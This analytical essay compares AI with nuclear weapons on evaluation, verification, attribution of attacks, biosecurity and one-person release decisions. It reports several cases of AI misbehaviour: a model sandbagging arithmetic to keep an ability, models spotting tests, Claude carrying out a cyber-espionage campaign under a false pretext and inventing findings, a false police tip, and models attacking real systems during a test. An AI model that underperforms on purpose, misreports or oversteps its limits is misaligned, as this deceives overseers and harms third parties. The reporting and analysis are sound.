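AI evaluations are less conclusive than nuclear tests. A 20-kiloton explosion proves that a bomb's design can produce that yield, but a model may score poorly on an evaluation only because the testers did not elicit its full ability. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from middling to nearly perfect with an adapter, although the model itself had not changed.

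A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A developer may therefore underestimate what its own model can do, a problem that rarely arises with nuclear weapons.

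Published scores can overstate a model's ability. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second, while the version people could download came 32nd. Test questions also get into training data, which raises scores without raising ability. And a company doesn't have to publish any scores for a model it hasn't released.

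### What outsiders can see

Rivals can test most frontier models themselves because the developers sell access to them, whereas no nuclear state has ever sold an enemy a warhead to test. American companies try to keep some Chinese customers out, but the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found show how hard that is. Anyone, including American developers, can download DeepSeek's models.

Rivals are therefore mostly uncertain about models that developers have not released. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, a model that a company held back for six months would score about seven points higher than its newest product. That gap is wider than the one between Claude Fable 5.2 and the previous record holder. If internal models speed up research, the gap could grow even if companies don't wait longer to release them.

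Public achievements reveal some of what AI developers can do. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and confirmed the proof the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Anyone who doubts the result can run the check again. By contrast, Truman's scientists needed more than two weeks and secret samples to conclude that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the president still doubted it.

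In September Stephen Weis, also of Anthropic, used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. Anyone can verify the result by multiplying the two factors. The result has more military relevance than the Riemann proof, because some encryption depends on such numbers being too hard to factor. PostQuantum.com reported that Claude had adapted existing software to run on graphics chips, so the result reflects both AI skill and a large supply of idle hardware. In October AFP reported that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers, including an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which took an engineer six hours with GPT-6 Astra. Customers discovered this ability using a product that rivals could also buy.

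An announced feat proves that an AI model can do at least that much, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much people contributed. Most of these feats also come from fields where answers are easy to check, and skill there may not carry over to planning a military campaign. The bigger difference from a nuclear test is that the developer decides whether to announce the result. The Soviet Union could not keep the fallout from its nuclear tests within its borders, but an intelligence agency that learned to break a rival's codes would keep that secret. Britain kept its reading of Germany's Enigma messages secret until the 1970s.

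Data centres are harder to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings, their cooling equipment and their power lines, and analysts use the images to estimate how many chips are inside. The images don't show whether those chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, or how good the developer's methods are. Methods improve so quickly that an analyst relying on year-old information about them could underestimate what a rival's chips can do by a factor of several.

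The remaining source of information is the other side's staff. According to Gordin, the West had no human spies in the Soviet Union while the American nuclear monopoly lasted. AI researchers, by contrast, change employers, talk to journalists and publish papers, so the Chinese government probably knows far more about Anthropic than Truman knew about the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk.

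Nuclear tests taught the public about the dangers of the weapons. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The news turned many people around the world against testing. The public sees AI mainly through products, so it learns mostly about AI's ordinary abilities. When a model becomes able to help design a pathogen, no similar event alerts the public unless someone uses the model for that purpose.

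### Whether a clear sign will mark AGI or superintelligence

In 1949, air filters picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute expects no equivalent way to detect the first deployment of a superintelligence. It thinks neither side's intelligence services could tell exactly when AI had reached that threshold or begun a sustained loop of self-improvement. People would probably come to accept gradually that a superintelligence existed, especially if it did not resemble a human mind.

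People were also slow to accept that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, which makes the contrast with AI less sharp. But the experts agreed on what an atomic bomb was, and they used samples to settle the matter in less than three weeks. AI experts could have complete access to a model and still disagree about whether it was AGI, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests.

A government may not need to settle that argument, because it needs to know whether a rival can break into its command networks or find its submarines, and those abilities have fairly clear tests. A superintelligence in wide use would also be hard to miss, because new drugs, materials and weapons would appear faster than people could have developed them. So the institute's argument is strongest for the first weeks or months, while the owner is using the system in secret, and that period matters most to a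 rival that hopes to catch up or interfere.

### Surprise, exaggeration and bluff

A government is more likely to be surprised when it can't see what its rival has. American forecasts of when the Soviets would get the bomb ranged from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said 20 years, partly because he had secretly bought up almost all the world's known uranium, which he could not say in public. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, CIA analysts repeated their estimate that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

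More information would not necessarily have helped the forecasters. Burr notes that CIA agents had learned that a Soviet-run operation in Germany was producing a metal used to make uranium, but that the office writing the forecasts ignored the finding. The shock over DeepSeek in January 2025 was similar, since the company had described its cheap and capable V3 model in a public paper a month before Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

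Uncertainty also leads governments to exaggerate a rival's strength, even if nobody lies or panics. Suppose planners must decide how advanced a rival to prepare for. Each month by which they underestimate it costs them u, and each month by which they overestimate it costs them v. Their expected cost is lowest if they prepare for the level that the rival has a probability of

u / (u + v)

of not exceeding. If underestimating is nine times as costly, they should prepare for a rival at the 90th percentile of their estimates. When the estimates follow a bell curve, that is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. Two rivals that are exactly level, each with a standard deviation of two months, will then each prepare for an opponent 2.6 months ahead. With a standard deviation of six months, each will prepare for one nearly eight months ahead, and each may take the other's preparations as evidence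 that it was right to worry.

American planners overestimated the Soviet arsenal after the first Soviet test. In October 1949 the Air Force judged that the Soviets could drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. Stalin had no bombs left at the time, and by the end of 1951 he had only a handful that an aircraft could deliver. Similar errors already occur with AI. When Jared Kaplan disclosed how much compute Anthropic had used to train its models, he noted that outside estimates had typically been too high.

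The Modern War Institute points out that uncertainty about the nuclear balance could also make states more cautious, because a government that doubts its information is less confident in a first strike. Uncertainty can therefore lead states to race faster in peacetime and hesitate more in a crisis.

The third consequence is that rivals can bluff about what they have. After Truman's announcement, the Soviet government suggested that the Americans had noticed blasting for construction work, and said it had known the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947. According to *Grave Doubts Held*, a press report in Papers Past, British scientists replied that anyone who could blast with atomic energy could also make a bomb. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed him until satellite photographs showed how few he had.

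False boasts about AI should be easier to expose than false boasts about nuclear weapons. A rival can ask for a demonstration, and the other side can have its model solve a hard problem in public without handing over the weights. Cyberattack skills are an exception, because demonstrating them on a real target shows the victim what to repair.

It is much harder for a government to prove that it lacks an ability than to prove that it has one. Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons by 2003, but American investigators later concluded that he had left some doubt about whether he still had them to deter Iran. United Nations inspectors searched Iraq and found no such weapons, but the United States invaded anyway. A government that promised not to build a superintelligence would face the same difficulty. Even if it showed inspectors every model it admitted to having, they would not know whether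 it was running a better one somewhere else.

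## Tracing an attack to those responsible

A government that can't see what its rival has built can still deter the rival from using it, as long as an attack would reveal who made it. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G, and the victim has a probability p of identifying the attacker and retaliating at a cost of C. If the would-be attacker does nothing, the victim may still punish it for somebody else's attack, with probability q. Restraint is then the better choice if

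(p − q) × C > G

When retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities, even a modest chance of it is enough to deter an attack. But if a state is at least as likely to be punished when it holds back as when it attacks, no threat will deter it, because holding back doesn't make it safer. Strategists therefore say that deterrence by punishment needs a "return address", meaning that the defender must be able to identify the attacker.

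A ballistic missile can be traced to where it was launched, because satellites detect the heat of the launch and radar follows the missile's path. A bomb hidden in a shipping container has no visible origin, so its victim would depend on nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material to find out where it came from.

### From debris to a list of suspects

Investigators of a nuclear attack would begin by collecting debris. In 1949 American aircraft collected only faint traces of the first Soviet test, far out over the Pacific. After an attack on a city, teams could also take samples from around the crater, where the fireball would have melted soil and concrete together with the remains of the bomb. Those remains would include unused fuel. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, split only about one of its six kilograms of plutonium.

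Laboratories would then dissolve the samples, separate the elements and count the atoms of each isotope, correcting for atoms that the explosion created or destroyed.

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of uranium-235 | How far the makers enriched the uranium |
| Uranium-236, which is almost absent from nature | Whether some of the uranium has been through a reactor |
| Share of plutonium-240 | How long the fuel stayed in the reactor (weapon makers take it out early) |
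| Americium-241 compared with plutonium-241 | How long ago a plant purified the plutonium |
| Traces of other metals, such as gallium | How the makers processed and alloyed the material |

The americium works as a clock. Plutonium-241 decays into it with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and chemists remove it when they purify plutonium. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age of the material in years is roughly

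t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R)

A sample with half as many americium atoms as plutonium-241 atoms is about 8.4 years old, so it can't have come from a plant that closed twenty years ago. Trace metals are less useful after an explosion, because the debris also contains steel and concrete from the city. They reveal more in smuggled material that police seize before anyone makes a bomb from it.

Next, investigators would compare the results with what they know about each country's stocks. They have records of fallout from old atmospheric tests, samples from inspections, and data on reactors and enrichment plants. They would rule out each country whose stocks didn't match, starting from a short list because only nine states have nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, intelligence agencies would search for missing material, suspicious shipments and intercepted messages.

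Libraries of samples are incomplete because no state gives its rivals samples from its weapons. In 2005 American scientists concluded that uranium surrendered by Libya had probably come from North Korea. They had no North Korean sample to compare it with, so they relied on ruling out other sources. Even a perfect match would identify only the maker of the material, and someone else might have stolen it before the attack.

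Forensic analysis is also slow. Early results might take days and a full comparison weeks or months, while the public would be demanding a response. After bombs on Madrid trains killed more than 190 people on 11 March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque group ETA within hours, but within days the evidence pointed to Islamists.

### Whether a state could hide behind terrorists

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that a state could not pass a bomb to terrorists and stay anonymous. They examined how often the group responsible had been identified in a decade of terrorist attacks, and relied very little on laboratory evidence. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, the rate was 97 per cent. The Belfer Center's brief on the study, *States Will Not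 Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives 73 per cent for high-casualty attacks in general.

They expect investigators who have identified the group to find its sponsor easily, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. In 2013 only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would see that giving a bomb to terrorists was as dangerous as using it openly. Even if the chance of discovery were 73 per cent and the sponsor ran no risk of being punished for other people's attacks, the attack would have to be worth nearly three quarters as much to the sponsor as avoiding its own destruction.

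The 97 per cent figure comes from conventional attacks, and many groups that carry out such attacks want credit for them. A group acting secretly for a state would have strong reason to stay silent. But the destruction of a city would lead to a larger investigation than any conventional bombing has.

The list of possible sponsors has also grown. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017. By June 2025 Iran, which arms the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, was close to having the material for a bomb. With three suspects instead of one, identifying the group behind an attack no longer identifies its sponsor so easily, so forensics matters more.

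Lieber and Press argue that a state may retaliate without proof. If Hezbollah attacked Israel with a nuclear bomb and Israel suspected Iran of supplying it, they doubt that lingering uncertainty would stop Israel from retaliating. According to The Wilson Quarterly, they conclude that officials should advertise their ability to find the culprit. Their argument is persuasive about deterring Iran, but retaliating on suspicion also raises the risk of punishing an innocent state. A state that expects to be blamed whatever it does has less reason to guard its nuclear stocks.

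### Four questions about an AI-assisted attack

After an AI-assisted cyberattack, investigators have to determine whether the attackers used AI, which model they used, who operated it, and which state or company is responsible. Attacks in autumn 2026 showed that investigators can answer some of these questions without making progress on the others.

Many of those attacks used Artex, an open-source program that lets a language model plan and carry out a break-in. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning of 5 December, lists signs that an AI agent is at work, including very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and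 the use of passwords the agent has just found. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, a usage that comes from an executive order by President Trump.

Some of these signs are easy to remove. Artex may put its name in the line of text that identifies a program to a website, but the FBI warns that attackers can change that line. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre finds such tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but expects this may change if their makers start to value stealth. A patient attacker could also slow the agent to a human pace.

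Detecting that an attack used AI does not reveal who launched it. On 22 October, the European Commission noticed an attack that reportedly disrupted its payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the commission confirmed the use of AI and that the European Union's cybersecurity service had reportedly identified the tool as Artex. Four weeks after the attack, the commission had not named an attacker. The FBI did not name an individual or group in its December warning either.

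Identifying the model used in an attack helps investigators less than identifying a bomb's plutonium, which only a few plants in the world could have made. Artex works with any language model, and a victim's logs show the commands that reached its network but usually contain no trace of the model that wrote them. The FBI learned more by examining Artex installations that attackers controlled, where DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were the most common. But anyone can use a DeepSeek model, so finding one is no evidence that the attacker was Chinese.

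### What account records reveal

The company that runs an AI model often has the best evidence about who used it in an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the attempted break-ins had succeeded.

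The operators gave Claude a target and told it they worked for a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

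Anthropic was unusually well placed to investigate because all the instructions to Claude went through its computers, while each victim could see only what happened on its own network. Claude also kept detailed notes on the systems it had found and the passwords it had stolen. At the peak, requests arrived several times a second, too fast for a person to be typing them. Over ten days the company mapped the operation, closed the accounts and warned victims.

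These records mattered more because other clues were scarce. Investigators often connect attacks by finding the same custom malicious code in each, but this group mostly used standard open-source tools. Working hours and personal habits also reveal less when an AI types the commands. Anthropic said in September 2026 that people often oversaw the work instead of doing it themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

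Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, but published no evidence linking the group to the Chinese government. Governments also keep such evidence secret to protect their sources. Still, a victim would need more than a company's unsupported claim to justify retaliation to its allies, particularly when that company campaigns for tougher controls on China.

Attackers can also make account records misleading. Amazon found groups with links to China stealing the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then spending the victims' credit to search for more keys. The British centre mentions illegal resellers of access to models. In both cases, the account records initially point to someone other than the attacker.

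If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own chips, no outside company has records of its use. If they use DeepSeek's online service, the records are in China, where American investigators can't demand them. Restricting closed models therefore makes attacks harder to trace, because a closed model's developer can't observe an attacker who switches to an open one.

### From the operator to a state

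Identifying the operator may not establish which government is responsible. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It isn't responsible for hackers merely because they live in the country or share its government's opinions, although it may have a duty to stop them once it knows what they are doing.

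The skill shown in an attack used to be a rough guide to who was responsible, because few groups without a state behind them could mount a long and complicated intrusion. CyberScoop, summarising Anthropic's September report, says that AI has removed the skill advantage that separated state hackers from lone criminals. In one case from the report, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing exploits. A victim judging by the quality of their work might have blamed an intelligence service.

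The use of Artex shows the same overlap. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the bureau's November alert, lists profit-motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the data of about 67,000 people. In another attack it lists, intruders went through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing computers, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed actors, so investigators can sometimes trace an attack made with a shared tool to a particular state.

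Artex's developer, whom The Record identifies as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, denied responsibility for crimes committed with the program and removed it from its public site, but copies still circulate. Companies also use programs like Artex to test their own defences, so blaming the developer is harder to justify than it would be if the tool had no legitimate use.

### How much of the difficulty comes from AI

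Cyberattacks were hard to trace before AI, but governments often traced them. The FBI blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures 25 days after the company discovered it in November 2014. The US government took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics with code that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

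Governments succeed in tracing attacks partly because they can start from evidence outside the damaged computer. They intercept messages, recruit informers and break into the attackers' own networks. AI changes little about what a spy can learn in the office where someone ordered the attack.

The contrast with nuclear weapons is therefore smaller for attribution than for punishment. North Korea and Russia kept hacking after Washington named them, because the usual penalties are sanctions and charges against officers who will never stand trial. In terms of the formula, p was fairly high and C was low. Better tracing would not have deterred them without larger penalties. If a cyberattack caused mass deaths, C might be very large, and p would probably rise too because governments would try much harder to find the culprit.

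AI also helps investigators. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the huge quantity of data from the 2025 campaign, and the same tools can compare malicious code or search years of network records. But when the attackers used Claude, it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so they lost some time checking its claims. An investigator who failed to check for similar errors could accuse the wrong government. AI can also help attackers plant false clues, for instance by writing code comments in another country's language.

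Biological attacks are hard to trace with or without AI. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers, and took about a year to learn that it had been an attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name its suspect, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and the National Academy of Sciences later found that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

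A pathogen may carry no mark of the AI model used to help make it. AI could also widen the list of suspects by giving more people the necessary skill, whereas the anthrax investigation relied partly on how few people could have done the work. Records of conversations with a closed model might help investigators, though. Anthropic says that it has blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, an American radio station. The company could search those conversations after an outbreak, but it would have no record of an attacker's work with an open model.

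### Harm that nobody intended

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude used the site's form to say it might have information about a killing (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay unacceptable.

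Three of the four questions have simple answers here. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic operated it and is responsible for it. But the police learned this only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them. No person had decided to mislead the police.

More serious cases became public the same month. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

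The faulty connection explains only part of this. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The company also found that its models had stayed within the exercises they were given and had never tried to hide what they did, which made the incidents easier to reconstruct. But the website's owners could not read Claude's transcripts, and what they saw would have looked very much like a deliberate attack.

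Nuclear technology has also caused unintended harm, through reactor accidents and mishandled weapons, but those cases involved mechanical failure or human error. No nuclear weapon has selected a target and planned how to reach it on its own while its owners believed it was part of an exercise. The nearest parallel may be the unarmed cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022. Pakistan tracked it back across the border, and India admitted the error two days later.

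Threatening retaliation can't deter an act that nobody decided on, but making developers pay for damage can make them more careful. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the developer has all the records. Strict liability, which many legal systems apply to blasting with explosives, makes the developer pay even if it was careful. The victim still has to find out which developer to sue, so strict liability would work best alongside a duty to keep transcripts and report incidents quickly.

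States have accepted strict liability towards one another for damage caused by space objects. Under a 1972 convention, the launching state must pay for any damage its object does on the ground, even if it was not at fault. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million. Governments could agree on a similar rule for AI systems operated from their territory.

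Such a rule would also reduce the value of a false excuse. A government caught attacking a rival's power grid could say that its model had misunderstood a test, and after the incidents of July 2026 that claim would be hard to dismiss. The full transcripts might show what the operators had asked for, but a government that had ordered the attack could delete or forge them.

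## Likenesses that critics of the comparison understate

With either AI or nuclear weapons, one careless party could do great harm to everyone else. This is one of the likenesses that don't appear among the properties on which nuclear strategy relies. AI lacks most of those properties, or has them only in part, and critics such as Horowitz and Kahn therefore conclude that the comparison misleads.

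### Harm that crosses borders

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, not its physics. With both, a failure can be irreversible and can hurt people far from whoever caused it. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. A pathogen could travel further, because it multiplies in its victims. The influenza of 1918 killed around 50 million people, several hundred times as many as the Hiroshima bomb.

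The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects that people who liken AI to a nuclear attack have the wrong disaster in mind. It expects AI to do its damage more as a nuclear winter would, through uncertain chains of disruption, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. The objection is fair about speed and certainty, but harm that spread like a nuclear winter would still cross borders. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would dim the sun, and people would starve in countries that had taken no part in the war.

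### The evidence on biological weapons

Early studies of whether language models help people make biological weapons were reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites two that tested planning on paper. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet alone, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

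Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a physical laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus, and participants received training only in laboratory safety. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

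Too few people finished in either group to conclude much from this result alone. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. On one task, growing cells, 69 per cent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference, or even hindered people slightly, but it probably didn't triple their chances. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory.

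Some readers took the result as proof that text can't replace tacit knowledge, the skill of hand and eye that people learn by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause in bad advice from the AI. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, a problem that a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task. But only 29 had used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, and 41 per cent of those succeeded. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the rest.

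The reanalysis came from RAND and SecureBio, a group that works on preventing biological attacks. SecureBio's scientists also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The gain from AI already looks large for tasks that don't involve a laboratory. The review cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet.

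Developers' assessments are less reassuring than the trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it can help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to invent a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold but not the higher one. It later reached the same judgement about Fable 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

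Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the company's tests of its November model. Teams had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem using the model, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold, but isn't convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The research group MCNAIR, reviewing the assessment of Mythos 5.1, asked for independent assessments.

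OpenAI let outsiders test its latest model before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61 per cent on a virology test where the expert baseline is about 22 per cent, although SecureBio saw no distinct jump over earlier models. With its outer filters off, an early version refused only 2 per cent of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and the versions with full safeguards refused every time.

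Test scores do not measure the probability of an attack, and Turner (2026) examines this gap in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. The choice of baseline matters too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helps novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3 does. Such a trial can show whether Beam adds to the danger, but not how large the danger already was. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, each increase in danger can look small while the total grows.

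Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they ask better questions and can spot wrong answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, and in all of them the users were scientists. She points out that the company blocked them although no law required it to.

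Critics can fairly say that nobody has yet caused mass deaths with a weapon that an AI model helped make, whereas by August 1945 everyone knew what an atomic bomb did. The claim that AI could help cause deaths on a similar scale is still a forecast. The evidence for it has grown stronger since the 2025 trial, mainly because the models have stopped making the errors that held the novices back.

### A few builders, on the scale of heavy industry

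By the end of 1952, three states had tested a nuclear weapon. In late 2026, three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, stood at or near the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. In both cases the cost kept others out. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman 2024) cites projections that data centres would grow from 4 per cent of American electricity use to 9 per cent by 2030. That figure is two years old and covers all data centres, not only those used for AI, but it is close to the share used by American uranium enrichment in the mid-1950s, roughly a tenth.

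Makrehchi accepts that AI is concentrated, but only in its production. As with earlier computing technologies, a few firms make the models, almost anybody can use them, and they spread cheaply once their weights are public. To build nuclear weapons after the United States did, a country needed its own reactors or enrichment plants, and Britain took seven years after Hiroshima to test a bomb. The best open-weight models, by contrast, have trailed the best closed ones by months.

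The critics' point limits how long concentration is useful, but the concentration still exists. A dangerous ability will probably appear first at one of a handful of companies, so a government that wants to examine it will have few companies to approach. The government would need to act quickly, however. Poneman notes that the Energy Department has traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD have moved to releasing a new AI chip every year. If an agency took six years to write its rules, the abilities it meant to regulate would already have spread.

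### One person's decision

An American president can order a nuclear launch from anywhere on Earth without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons compares this with the authority of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions. Both kinds of authority make people uneasy. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Some nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch, but China's "Chairman Responsibility System", described in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, apparently does not.

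Gibbons also reports the main objection, made by two experts in *Foreign Affairs*, that there is no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. A nuclear launch kills people directly, within about half an hour, while releasing a model does harm only later, if other people misuse it.

A chief executive's decision is not always final either. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the US government took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. No government can call back a launched missile or downloaded weights, so publishing a model's weights is the decision that most resembles a launch.

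These differences make the case for a second approver stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Defenders of sole authority usually argue that a president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond. A company releasing an AI model is under less time pressure, though it loses some sales if it takes another month.

AI also has several people with this authority at once, and the risk grows with their number. Suppose each of *n* chief executives has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them releases such a model is

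1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance that at least one company makes the mistake is 14 per cent with three companies and 40 per cent with ten. In practice, their mistakes would overlap because they use similar tests, which would lower these figures. Commercial pressure would raise them, because a chief executive who expects a rival to release anyway has less reason to wait.

### Builders who warn

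In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, scientists who had built the bomb founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the group's founding belief that scientists have an ethical duty to see that their work is put to good use. AI's builders also spoke up, and earlier in their technology's life. In May 2023, hundreds of leading AI figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have all voiced concern about safety while competing to build stronger models.

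The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to stop such work once it has started. Its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet nearly all the scientists stayed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and an opinion piece in Common Dreams calls him the only scientist to resign from the project on ethical grounds.

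Sceptics say that warnings from AI companies are also good advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. The physicists who gave warnings in 1945 had no such commercial interest. They were also describing a weapon that had destroyed two cities, whereas the people building AI disagree among themselves about systems that don't exist yet. The commercial interest is a reason to discount what chief executives say, but it is less of a reason to discount the same warnings from employees who give up their pay to make them.

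Warnings have changed policy before, within limits. The atomic scientists lobbied for civilian control of nuclear energy and largely got it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also wanted international control but failed to get it.

### The nuclear order when it was new

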